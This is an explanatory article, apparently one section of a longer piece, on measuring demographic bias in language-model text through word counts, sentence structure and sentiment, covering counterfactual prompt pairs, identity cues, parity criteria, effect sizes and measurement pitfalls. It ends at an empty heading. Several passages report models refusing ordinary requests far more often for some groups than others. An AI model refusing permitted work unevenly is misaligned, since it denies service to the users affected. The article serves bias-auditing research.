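# Measuring Demographic Bias in Language-Model Text by Length, Syntax and Sentiment

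## What is compared, and why use such simple measures?

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people use them to draft letters, plan careers and ask about symptoms. The models learn from text written by people, including their prejudices, so researchers want to know whether the models treat social groups differently. A common test is to write one prompt, change only the words that identify a person's group, and compare the replies. Many such studies compare only how long the replies are, how complex their sentences are and how positive they sound.

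Each request combines a base prompt, which stays the same, with an identity cue, which changes. The cue can be a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. A cue that states the group outright, such as "older woman", is an identity label. Two prompts that differ only in the cue, together with the two texts they produce, form a counterfactual pair. The second text stands in for what the model would have written if the person had belonged to another group. Surface measures, such as word counts, are calculated from the form of a text, without judging whether its content is right.

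For example, an auditor might fill the gap in the base prompt "Write about the ___ who has just joined our book club" with "older woman" and then with "younger woman", run each version three times, and build a table like the one below. The figures are invented to show the layout. Tree depth is the number of steps from a sentence's main word to its most deeply nested word, averaged here over the sentences in a text. The sentiment score runs from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

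| Identity label | Run | Words | Words per sentence | Tree depth | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| older woman | 1 | 180 | 15.0 | 4.8 | 0.82 |
| older woman | 2 | 208 | 16.0 | 5.2 | 0.64 |
| older woman | 3 | 170 | 17.0 | 5.3 | 0.73 |
| **older woman** | **mean** | **186** | **16.0** | **5.1** | **0.73** |
| younger woman | 1 | 198 | 18.0 | 5.6 | 0.70 |
| younger woman | 2 | 187 | 17.0 | 5.1 | 0.85 |
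| younger woman | 3 | 224 | 16.0 | 5.2 | 0.76 |
| **younger woman** | **mean** | **203** | **17.0** | **5.3** | **0.77** |

The younger woman gets 17 more words on average. But an auditor who did only one run for each woman, and happened to get run 2, would have reported that the older woman gets 21 more.

### Why a single pair proves nothing

The runs differ because generating text usually involves random choices. As Chang and Bergen (2023) explain in *Language Model Behavior*, a model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It can pick the most probable token every time, but more often it draws at random, either from the whole list or from a shortlist of likely tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw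 favours the likely ones. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a different draw in the first sentence can change the rest of the answer.

The resulting spread is large. Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025), in *CASTILLO*, collected ten answers to each of several thousand prompts from 13 open models, with all settings fixed. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, the standard deviation of answer length averaged between 7% and 45% of the mean. For answers averaging 200 words, that is 14 to 90 words, and none of it is due to a change of identity, because the answers compared were all to the same prompt.

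A single pair of responses can still look damning. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a user who typed only "What is 44:4". An early version of GPT-4o-mini, before its final stage of training, interpreted this as a ratio of adults to infants for "Melissa" and as something to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms for "Anthony". The difference may reflect a stereotype, but one response per name is too little evidence to show it. The finished model's response for both names was that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

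Counting how many pairs differ does not solve the problem, as Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Instability Floors*. They ran a clinical agent, a model that takes a series of decisions about a patient, ten times on each of sixteen invented cases without changing a word. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. If a model makes a yes-or-no decision with probability *p*, two runs of the same prompt disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If a change of identity moves *p* by δ, the expected rate of disagreement is the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*) for the two identities, plus δ². Suppose a model refers one patient to a specialist in 30% of runs and an otherwise identical patient in 40%. Their outcomes will disagree 46% of the time, with 45 points due to chance and only one to the ten-point gap. To see the full gap, the auditor has to keep track of direction and compare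 the two referral rates.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token, does not always make its answers consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that three of the four models they served locally stopped contradicting themselves at this setting, but a model hosted by an outside provider did not. Even when the answer is stable, trivial changes to the prompt's wording could have produced a different one. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticizes earlier collections of paired prompts on this ground, because their designers tacitly assumed that any difference within a pair came from the identity. It proposes paraphrasing the prompt without changing its meaning and using the resulting differences as a baseline.

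Averaging over many texts works, because noise that hides the difference between two texts can be negligible in a mean. Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, repeated their requests to GPT-5.2 five times and found that the averages varied 5 to 18 times less between runs than between identity cues. An auditor has to measure the noise to know whether it is negligible, but Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, observe that few audits report how often a model changes its answer when given the same prompt again.

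### Text about a group and answers to a user

The term "bias audit" covers two different experiments. In one, the model describes a member of a group, who takes no part in the exchange and may never read the text. Korpan (2025), in *Encoding Inequity*, told GPT-4o that it was a caregiving robot for a certain kind of person and asked for its characteristics, its duties and a typical scenario. The 138 identity labels ranged from "Bangladeshi person" to "person with dementia". Texts for disability labels averaged 732 words, 16.75 words per sentence and a sentiment score of 0.125, compared with 723 words, 18.85 words per sentence and 0.153 for labels of race, ethnicity and nationality.

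In the other experiment, the group member is the one asking. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) opened each prompt with a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional", followed by a request for career advice. In December 2025 and January 2026, they sent 30 base prompts under eight identities to GPT-4 (the January 2024 version) and Llama-3.1-70B. Llama's average sentiment score ranged from 0.55 in answers to older immigrant women to 0.79 in those to younger US-born men.

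Eloundou and colleagues use the terms third-person and first-person fairness for the same division. Both can matter in one chat. In their example, Lakisha asks a chatbot for help with a reference letter for Emily, and the reply affects Lakisha as the user and Emily as the subject.

The distinction matters because the same difference in sentence length concerns portrayal in text about a group, but service in answers to its members. Suppose sentences come out two words shorter for disabled people. In text about them, Korpan suggests that the simpler sentences may reflect a generalised or paternalistic picture, which reaches every reader, disabled or not. In an answer to a disabled user, the shorter sentences may be condescending or may be easier to use, and the user cannot see what anyone else received. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that a good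 score on one kind of audit cannot stand in for a score on the other, because a model might never disparage a group in a story and still give its members vaguer advice. They base this conclusion on what the audits measure, and did not run both kinds on the same prompts to see how often the results differ.

### The parity criterion

What would equal treatment look like in numbers? Most of this work relies on some version of parity: when the identity label is irrelevant to the request, the distribution of a score should not depend on the label. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, gave the idea a precise form for sentiment. Let *P*(*x*) be the distribution of sentiment scores over all the texts a model might produce from prompt *x*, and let *x*′ be the same prompt with the identity swapped. The model is fair in their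 sense if

*W*₁(*P*(*x*), *P*(*x*′)) < ε

for every swap, where ε is a tolerance that somebody has to choose and *W*₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance. With scores between 0 and 1, the distance has a plain reading. Pick a cutoff, find the share of texts above it for each prompt, and take the difference between the shares. *W*₁ is the average of that difference over all possible cutoffs.

To illustrate this with occupations, they had GPT-2, a 2019 model, continue the sentence "My friend is a/an ..., and we" 1,000 times each for "baker" and "accountant". The baker texts scored as more positive, with a distance of 0.13 between the two sets of scores. On average, the share of texts above a randomly drawn sentiment cutoff therefore differed by 13 percentage points between the two occupations.

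Parity in this sense requires more than equal averages. If every text about one group scores 0.5, while half the texts about another score 0.2 and half score 0.8, the means are equal but the distance is 0.3, and a person in the second group has an even chance of getting a markedly colder text. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) uses this distance as a practical test for applications whose prompts mention protected attributes, and *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) extends the principle to any measure of difference between two batches of sampled texts.

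The condition about irrelevance is important. *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) borrows from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman the idea that harmful bias is systematic error based on factors irrelevant to the task. Age is relevant to a question about pensions but not to a request for help with a spreadsheet. Huang and colleagues recognised that a model that learned to ignore the sensitive words altogether would be perfectly fair by their measure but might write worse text, because a good continuation should fit its context.

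Not everyone wants strict equality either. In *ROBBIE*, a study from Meta, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) took a model's overall rate of toxic or disparaging text as a background level and asked which groups might have a higher rate. Unusually kind treatment of a group doesn't count against a model under this rule, although it would under strict equality.

### Why count words at all?

Surface measures look crude for detecting bias, but part of their appeal is that they cost little. Abeliuk and colleagues gave models 27 requests in Spanish, using 20 Chilean name profiles in one experiment and 118 in another. The fees for the first two models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5-7B, came to less than $3 in total, and counting the words afterwards costs almost nothing.

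The counts are also repeatable, since two laboratories that apply the same rule to the same text get the same number. That is not true of human raters. Many researchers now use a second language model to grade the first, but its scores are not reliably repeatable either. Abeliuk and colleagues compared such graders with people and found rank correlations of 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. At OpenAI, Eloundou and colleagues found that their grader matched human judgements of gender stereotypes closely and those of racial stereotypes less well. A grader may also be biased about the groups under study. Repeatability does not guarantee validity, however, because a sentiment program can return the same wrong score every time.

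Simple measures such as word count can also be used when a question has no correct answer. If two users ask "How do I get promoted?", an auditor cannot mark the advice they receive as right or wrong, but can check whether one user got less advice or got it in a more hesitant tone.

Perhaps the strongest reason is that cruder signs of bias have become rare. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues first looked for refusals, but both models answered all 240 prompts. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of the response pairs from random English prompts. An audit that counts only refusals or insults would have little or nothing to compare in such data, whereas length, syntax and sentiment can be measured in every text. However, a gap in these measures is much harder to interpret than a refusal.

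For most of the 2010s, researchers measured bias by the distances between word representations inside the model, according to Gupta and colleagues' survey of 273 papers. As models grew and companies restricted access to their inner workings, researchers turned to the output. In 2019 Sheng and colleagues had models complete openings such as "The woman worked as", and the BOLD dataset later drew similar openings from Wikipedia. ROBBIE still used completions in 2023, testing five families of models that had not yet been trained on human feedback with six sets of prompts. Audits shifted to chatbots after these became the usual way to use a model. In 2024 Eloundou and colleagues regenerated replies to the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations under different user names. Korpan's study of caregiving descriptions followed in 2025, and the 2026 studies by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues and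 by Abeliuk and colleagues examined the advice that models give to the person asking.

### P-values and effect sizes

An auditor sees only a sample from each of the distributions that the parity criterion compares, and even a perfectly fair model will produce samples that differ a little. Two numbers help in judging a gap. The first, the p-value, is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the label made no difference. A p-value of 0.03 means this would happen about three times in a hundred. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the model is fair, and it does not measure the size of the gap.

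An effect size measures how large a difference is. The most common is Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between means by a standard deviation. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues subtracted one identity's score from the other's for each base prompt, then divided the mean of those differences by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Their results for Llama show that a larger effect can have a higher p-value. Answers to older immigrant women scored 0.20 lower in sentiment than answers to younger immigrant men, with *d* = −0.39 and p = 0.047. The gap with younger US-born men was larger, at 0.24 with *d* = −0.46, but its p-value was 0.070, because the test they used is based on the ranks of the differences and *d* is based on their mean. Reporting only results with p below 0.05 would therefore keep the smaller gap and drop the larger one. Neither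 result is strong evidence, since these were the most extreme of 28 comparisons and the p-values are not corrected for the number of comparisons.

The p-value depends on sample size much more than *d* does. With 30 base prompts, GPT-4's sentiment gap between older and younger US-born men had a *d* of 0.30 and a p-value of 0.164. With 40,000 prompts, a gap of one-fiftieth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.02) would have a p-value below 0.001.

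## How is identity put into the prompt, and does the choice change the result?

The two prompts in a counterfactual pair nearly always differ in more than identity, so comparing them rarely isolates its effect. A first name suggests age and class as well as race, a dialect changes the grammar of the request, and an earlier conversation can make the prompt several times longer. Most auditors have used only one kind of cue to represent a group. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the results depend heavily on which cue is used.

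### Four kinds of cue

Tonneau and colleagues tried four identity cues on the same requests. In one request, a user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor. To add an identity label, the researchers put the note "User is a Black male" before the request, in the style of a chatbot's stored memory. Other auditors have the user state the label, as Amiri-Margavi and colleagues did, or assign it to the model as a role ("You are a Hispanic woman").

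A label makes the group clear, but few people introduce themselves with one before asking about their weight, and the conversation can become about the stated identity. *I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) tested BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot from Meta, with one-line introductions. The chatbot replied "I'm sorry to hear that" to "I'm an autistic dad."

With a first name, the note becomes "User name is Tyrone". This cue is more realistic, because chatbots often have a user's name on file, but it is less specific. Tonneau and colleagues drew on three published lists of names. The names for Black women on one list include Hattie, Minnie and Mable, while those on another include Jamiya and Taniyah, which sound several generations younger. The names for White men include Yitzchok and Stavros, which suggest a religion or a country as much as a race. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025),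 in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, used surnames and found that models occasionally turned Mr. Jeanbaptiste, meant to be a Black American, into a history enthusiast from Paris. Spelling can matter too, since *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) links a model's treatment of a first name to the number of tokens in it as well as to its demographic associations. But names are easy to adapt to another country, as Abeliuk and colleagues did for Chile.

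A prompt can signal identity through dialect, which changes the wording of the request itself, as in "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5 nano translate their prompts into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked all 546 distinct components and corrected two. Not every Black American speaks this dialect, and it differs from standard English in formality as well as racial association. The comparison is also uneven, because the "White" version is the original prompt in standard English.

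The last cue is an earlier conversation. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed each of 8,011 real chats, from people who had reported their demographics, before an unrelated question about health, law, benefits, politics or pay. This is the most natural of the four cues, since any question after the first in a chat has a history. It also brings in the most unrelated material.

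The table shows how the cues changed the prompts themselves in Tonneau and colleagues' study. Reading grade is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade needed to follow a text. The last column gives the share of prompts with a Black cue for which GPT-5.2 answered "Black" when asked to guess the user's race.

| Cue | Words | Tree depth | Sentiment score | Reading grade | Recognised as Black |
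|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 5.0 | −0.19 | 6.1 | – |
| Label | 49 | 5.0 | −0.19 | 7.7 | 99% |
| First name | 48 | 5.0 | −0.19 | 7.2–7.3 | 9–36% |
| Dialect | 42 | 4.9 | −0.19 | 5.4 | 10% |
| Earlier conversation | 182–288 | 5.9–6.2 | +0.93 to +0.99 | 10.6–11.2 | 0.2% |

The type of identity cue alone explains 45% of the variance in the prompts' reading grade. Including an earlier conversation raises a prompt's reading grade by about five and shifts its sentiment from mildly negative to very positive, mainly because the conversation contains a chatbot's polite replies.

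### A different cue can reverse the finding

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, published in January 2026, combined these cues with 14,440 base prompts to make 14.8 million prompts for two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, and a frontier model, GPT-5.2. The models had to answer yes-or-no questions about health and law, or name a starting salary. The right answer never depended on race or gender, the two attributes tested.

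For each base prompt, the researchers subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with one. This gave every cue a list of shifts, one per prompt. If two cues work the same way, their shifts should rise and fall together across prompts. The lists for Black and White cues of the same type had a correlation of about 0.98, while the lists for the same group signalled by different types of cue had a correlation of only about 0.66. How the prompt signalled identity therefore mattered more than which identity it signalled. Part of the reason is probably that the prompt adds the same note for a Black name as for a White name, and the model may be responding to the note.

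The choice of names had little effect on these outcomes. The three lists hardly overlap, and their names differ in generation and religion, but the shifts they produced correlated at about 0.99. Names and labels also agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84. Dialect agreed least with the other cues, with an average correlation of 0.49.

The choice of cue can reverse the direction of a measured bias. For each of the nine combinations of model and task, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by that for White users. In eight of the nine, at least one cue put Black users ahead and another put them behind, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The count was the same for gender. The verdict from a single cue differed from the majority verdict of all the cues 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The gaps were small. In GPT-5.2's health advice,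 the ratio ranged from 0.993 to 1.077 depending on the cue. By contrast, in a smaller repeat test, the share of "yes" answers ranged from 72% to 92% across cue conditions. It is not surprising that the direction of the gap is unstable when the cue affects the answers so much more than the group does.

The study offers two explanations. First, some cues barely signal race to the models, as the last column of the table shows. Second, models respond to the changes in language that accompany the cues. OLMo2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect shifted its answers by 4% to 8%, the largest dialect gaps of any model. Reading grade also predicted the answers in all nine combinations, but the direction varied. Each extra grade was associated with $254 less in GPT-5.2's salary advice and $400 more in OLMo2's.

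These outcomes are all decisions, and a one-word answer has no sentence structure to analyse, so the study does not show that cues change the length, syntax or sentiment of a longer reply. It does give reason to expect a problem for measuring these properties in replies, because the cues change the same properties in the prompt. If a model tends to match the tone or complexity of earlier text, an audit based on chat histories could find a group difference that comes from the style of the chats. A sentence-length gap found with labels has been shown only for labels until someone also finds it with another cue.

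### High correlations and disappearing gaps

A second large comparison, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), found closer agreement between cues than Tonneau and colleagues did, but it measured agreement differently. It collected 10.5 million responses from seven models, including GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Its six cues were names, labels and chat histories, in two varieties each, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the shifts away from the no-cue answer. Raw answers will agree across cues even if the cues shift them in unrelated directions, because some symptoms call for a doctor whoever has them.

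Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, Weeber and colleagues found a significant gap between groups in 20 when the user stated a label, but in only one when a name appeared in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message). They suggest that a model takes an unprompted "I am" statement as a hint to tailor its answer. Real chat histories produced nine significant gaps, and only two of those showed the same pattern with any other cue. They therefore warn that labels may overstate the differences that ordinary users would meet. Their one open-ended task, writing about political issues, showed few gaps, but a second model scored those texts for political stance, so the result is weak evidence about length or syntax.

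Chat histories pose a separate problem because people from different groups talk about different things. Kearney and colleagues reported that Llama 3 treated Black and White users differently on just under half of the study's medical questions, but they measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which can shift without changing the answer. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) recorded the actual answers of three other models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between any two groups was $342 on average. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

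The topic of the chats was the best predictor of the advice. Chats about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations and chats about job hunting to lower ones. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps to explain why they got slightly lower figures. Neplenbroek and colleagues also asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess users' demographics from their chats. It did better than always naming the most common group for only two of the seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. The lower salary advice can still harm a younger user, but an auditor cannot conclude from it that the model recognised a young person. Matching the topics partly solves this problem. In one of the two chat collections that Tonneau and colleagues used, people from different groups had opened with the same request, so the histories could start from a common point.

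### Persona wording and stereotypes

In 2025, Lutz and colleagues studied text closer to the kind that surface measures describe. They had five open models write self-descriptions and social media profiles in the role of people from 15 groups. They gave the role as a direct instruction, a third-person description or an interview, and signalled identity with a surname and title, a plain label ("a Hispanic woman") or a form-like entry ("a person of gender 'female'"). Combining these made nine types of prompt, and they collected 100 responses for each version of a prompt. They then counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often in texts for one group than in texts for a reference group, here White or male personas.

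Surnames and interviews produced the fewest marked words in all five models. They also narrowed the differences between groups. Compared with plain labels, surnames reduced the standard deviation of the marked-word count across groups by 3 to 11 words, depending on the model. An audit that used only "You are a Hispanic woman" would therefore have found more stereotyping than an audit of the same model and task that used "Ms. Garcia".

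Lutz and colleagues recommend the interview format and regard names as useful but risky. Names may have produced good results only because the models did not recognise the group a name was meant to signal, and so could not stereotype it. Tonneau and colleagues found low recognition rates for first names, which makes this plausible, although their names and most of their models were different. An auditor should check that the model recognised the group before interpreting a small gap as fair treatment.

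In the same experiment, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not in English, even though every prompt was. The figure was at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group. This happened mostly when the prompt used a plain label for identity, and almost never when it used a surname. English readability formulas and sentiment programs still return a number for a Spanish text, but the number is meaningless, so auditors need to detect such texts and report them separately.

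### Labels differ in more than the group they name

Labels vary greatly in length and familiarity. The HolisticBias collection by Smith and colleagues has 594 of them, from "Deaf" to "who incurred a traumatic brain injury". It includes words meant to be nonsense, such as "blicket", to test how models handle unfamiliar words, although one of these, "tannin", is a real word. This precaution is sensible because a sentiment or length score would count confusion about a word as a difference in how the model responds to the group. For example, when a speaker praised "BIPOC moms", BlenderBot 2.0 asked what BIPOC was. When the researchers listed the most and least predictable labels for a model, they compared only labels with the same number of tokens.

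To prepare the collection for translation, *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2023) dropped rare words ("affianced"), words that are always insulting ("trailer trash"), near-duplicates ("American Indian" beside "Native American") and combinations that make no sense ("senior-citizen child"). Any audit can use these criteria as a checklist.

Choosing a baseline is harder because the model may assume an identity when the prompt doesn't state one. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o mini, write dialogue for 100 social situations with and without stated identities. The unlabelled replies were closest in meaning to those for a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, Caucasian, atheist man with centrist views. When Tonneau and colleagues gave no identity cue, Llama and OLMo2 guessed that nearly every user was White, while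 GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown".

The choice between "person" and "man" as a baseline also affects what is being compared. Comparing "disabled person" with "man" changes the stated gender as well as the disability. Comparing "disabled man" with "man" keeps the gender constant, but one label is still a word longer. "Non-disabled man" matches the length, but few people use the phrase. For GPT-2, in sentences beginning "I love", "able-bodied" was among the most predictable disability labels and "non-disabled" among the least. However, community reviewers had marked "able-bodied" as a term to avoid. Since every option has a drawback, it is safer to report the gap against two baselines and check whether it holds for both.

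A single label also represents a broad category poorly. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020) reports that words suggested by BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, led to a negative sentiment score 18% of the time for phrases describing people without disabilities, 9% for Down's syndrome and 35% for mobility impairments. An auditor who tested only Down's syndrome would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about disability from one who tested only mobility impairments.

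The same condition can be worded in two standard ways. Identity-first language puts the condition before the noun ("autistic person"), and person-first language puts it after ("person with autism"). Person-first wording adds a word and, within the phrase, a level of tree depth. It also stresses the individual, whereas identity-first wording can affirm membership of a community. According to a survey cited in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), 87% of autistic American adults prefer identity-first wording. Yet *Intersectional Bias in Causal Language Models* (2021) found that GPT-2's texts scored more positively when the prompt used "with a disability" rather than "disabled", though the difference was not significant. If an audit mixes the two forms, for example by comparing "person with dementia" with "Bangladeshi person", differences in its results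 may reflect grammar as well as group. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) treats the wording as a separate variable to test.

Finally, some labels have other meanings. "Straight", "pan", "ace" and "alien" are in HolisticBias, and a request about "a straight man" may produce a text about honesty or comedy. Metaphors such as "blind to the risks" cause a related problem in the output. *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm* (2023) notes that researchers usually exclude metaphorical uses of disability terms because they skew sentiment without referring to anyone's identity.

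### When the answer repeats the label

A model that receives a label usually repeats it, and the repetition alone can create a difference in length. "Person with dementia" is one word longer than "Bangladeshi person", so nine mentions would add nine words to a text. That equals the gap Korpan found between the average lengths for disability labels and for labels of race, ethnicity and nationality. Ruling out repetition as the explanation would require counting how often GPT-4o used each label.

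Suppose a model writes the same two sentences about two new members of a book club:

- "The new member is a woman with chronic pain. The woman with chronic pain loves mysteries and brings great snacks."
- "The new member is an older woman. The older woman loves mysteries and brings great snacks."

We can score the texts with a toy sentiment program that adds a point for "loves" and "great" and subtracts one for "pain". We can then replace both labels with "woman", correct "an" to "a", and score the texts again.

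| Text | Words | Syllables | Words per sentence | Sentiment points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "woman with chronic pain" | 20 | 27 | 10 | 0 |
| "older woman" | 16 | 23 | 8 | +2 |
| Either text with "woman" | 14 | 19 | 7 | +2 |

Every difference disappears because only the label differed. In a real audit, any gap that remains after the replacement comes from the rest of the text. Before looking for stereotypes, Lutz and colleagues similarly replaced names, pronouns and demographic terms repeated from the prompt with "[identity]", so that "I am Ms. Garcia" became "I am [identity]". For measuring syntax, an ordinary noun is a better replacement than a bracketed tag, which a grammar program may misread. Another useful check is to swap the labels between two finished texts. The rest of each text stays the same, so any change in its score must come from the label.

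Replacement misses paraphrases, such as "her condition". It also hides a difference that may matter, since a text that mentions a woman's illness in every sentence portrays her differently from one that mentions it once. Auditors should therefore report the scores before and after replacement, together with the number of mentions. Removing the label also leaves the rest of the portrayal in place. In Lutz and colleagues' study, a simple classifier identified the group a self-description belonged to with over 90% accuracy, even with identity terms masked.

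## What does the length of an answer reveal?

A longer answer may contain more help, or only more politeness and repetition. A word count cannot distinguish the two, so an auditor who finds a gap in length still has to read the texts to find out what the extra words contribute. How the program measures length also affects the size of the gap, and sometimes whether there is one.

### Words, tokens, characters and sentences

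Suppose a chatbot that helps to run a book club sends this reply to a new member:

> Don't worry, Nancy. Bring:
> - a pen
> - a notebook

The table gives several measurements of this reply and of the same reply addressed to Oluwaseun. The tokens come from an invented tokenizer (a program that splits text into tokens for a model). It treats each word, punctuation mark and list dash as one token, except that it splits "Don't" into two and "Oluwaseun" into four.

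| Measure | Counting rule | Nancy | Oluwaseun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Split at spaces | 10 | 10 |
| Words | Split at spaces, ignore list dashes | 8 | 8 |
| Words | Unbroken runs of letters | 9 | 9 |
| Sentences | End at a full stop, "!" or "?" | 2 | 2 |
| Sentences | Also end at a line break | 4 | 4 |
| Characters | Include spaces and line breaks | 47 | 51 |
| Tokens | Invented tokenizer | 14 | 17 |

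The word counts differ because the first rule counts the two dashes as words and the third splits "Don't" into "Don" and "t". The sentence count matters more, because treating a line break as the end of a sentence cuts the average sentence from four words to two. A group whose answers contain more bulleted lists can then seem to get shorter sentences. Auditors should choose one rule, state it and apply it to every text.

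Only the character and token counts change with the name. Real tokenizers also split some names into several tokens, and the splits differ between tokenizers. According to *Nichelle and Nancy*, BERT keeps "Nancy" whole while GPT-2 splits it into "N" and "ancy". Among 5,748 first names from US voter files, White names and men's names were the most likely to be a single BERT token. If a chatbot greets users by name, token counts could therefore suggest that Black users get longer answers even when every answer has the same number of words.

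Word count is a better default than token count for measuring how much text a reader receives. Token counts are useful for measuring cost, but a provider's count may include reasoning that the user never sees.

### Caps, instructions and refusals

Most audits cap output length in tokens, which can hide a real difference between groups. Suppose one group's answers would run to 150, 190 and 260 tokens and another's to 150, 230 and 300, giving means of 200 and 227. A cap of 200 tokens lowers the means to 180 and 183, which removes most of the gap. The cap also leaves unfinished sentences, which distort measures of syntax. An auditor should set the cap well above the longest expected answer and report how many texts in each group reached it.

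A prompt that sets the length has a similar effect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B for "a short one-sentence response" to each of 2,219 prompts. The limit suited their study, which compared refusals and similarity to a reference text, but it leaves little room for answers to differ in length. In the African American Vernacular English version, they asked for "a quick lil' one-sentence response", so the instruction about length changed along with the dialect.

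Instructions about role and tone can change the length of an answer even when they don't mention length. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding*, Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025) had models write replies to hateful posts. On one collection of posts, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 44 words with a plain prompt, 77 when told to act as a charity worker and 102 when also told to be compassionate. GPT-4o mini averaged 60, 80 and 96 words with the same three prompts. These differences appeared without any change in identity label, so auditors should keep role and tone fixed when they change the label.

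Refusals distort length comparisons the most, because a model may refuse some groups more often than others. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B answer a survey about abortion stigma in the role of 627 different people. The model refused at least once in three runs for 75.0% of personas whose race was "Other", but for only 8.1% of White personas. If an audit had those refusal rates, and every full answer had 200 words and every refusal had 20, the average length would be 65 words for the "Other" group and 185 for the White group, although the full answers were equally long.

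Leaving out the refusals is also a problem, because the auditor would then be comparing a quarter of one group's requests with over nine-tenths of the other's, and the answered requests may be the less sensitive ones. It is safer to report each group's refusal rate first, and then compare lengths on base prompts that the model answered for both groups.

Length alone does not identify a refusal, because a disclaimer that gives no answer can be as long as a short answer. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions about photographs of people, separates refusals into blank outputs, general disclaimers without an answer, and explicit refusals. Qwen2-VL, one of the models audited, refused in one of these ways for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people.

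A model can also comply and add a warning, which makes the text longer. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, call this a partial refusal. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B for demeaning text about 41 groups and had each model classify its own ambiguous responses. Compared with human labels, the classifications had an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 98% for full refusals but only 56% for partial refusals, so a person should check a sample of the partial refusals.

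When a model refused a prompt for every group within an attribute, such as gender, refusals to write about men were longer on average than those about other genders. These longer refusals do not indicate better service, because the prompts asked for abuse.

### Medians and log ratios

Answer lengths are usually skewed because a few answers can be very long, but none can have fewer than zero words. Five answers of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 540 words have a mean of 200, which is longer than four of the five. Their median, the middle value, is 120. If the gap between two groups' mean lengths differs from the gap between their medians, a few very long answers may be the cause.

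The logarithm of the ratio between two lengths is another good summary. For each base prompt, divide the length of one group's answer by the length of the other's, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over the prompts:

*D* = mean of ln(*L*ₐ / *L*ᵦ)

A value of 0.05 means that the first group's answers are about 5% longer, because *e* to the power 0.05 is 1.051. Reading the value as a percentage works only when it is small, since a log difference of 0.5 means 65% longer. With logarithms, ten extra words in a 100-word email also count as much as 100 extra words in a 1,000-word essay, whereas the essay would dominate an average of raw differences. Blank outputs need separate treatment, because zero has no logarithm.

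### Workplace requests in two styles

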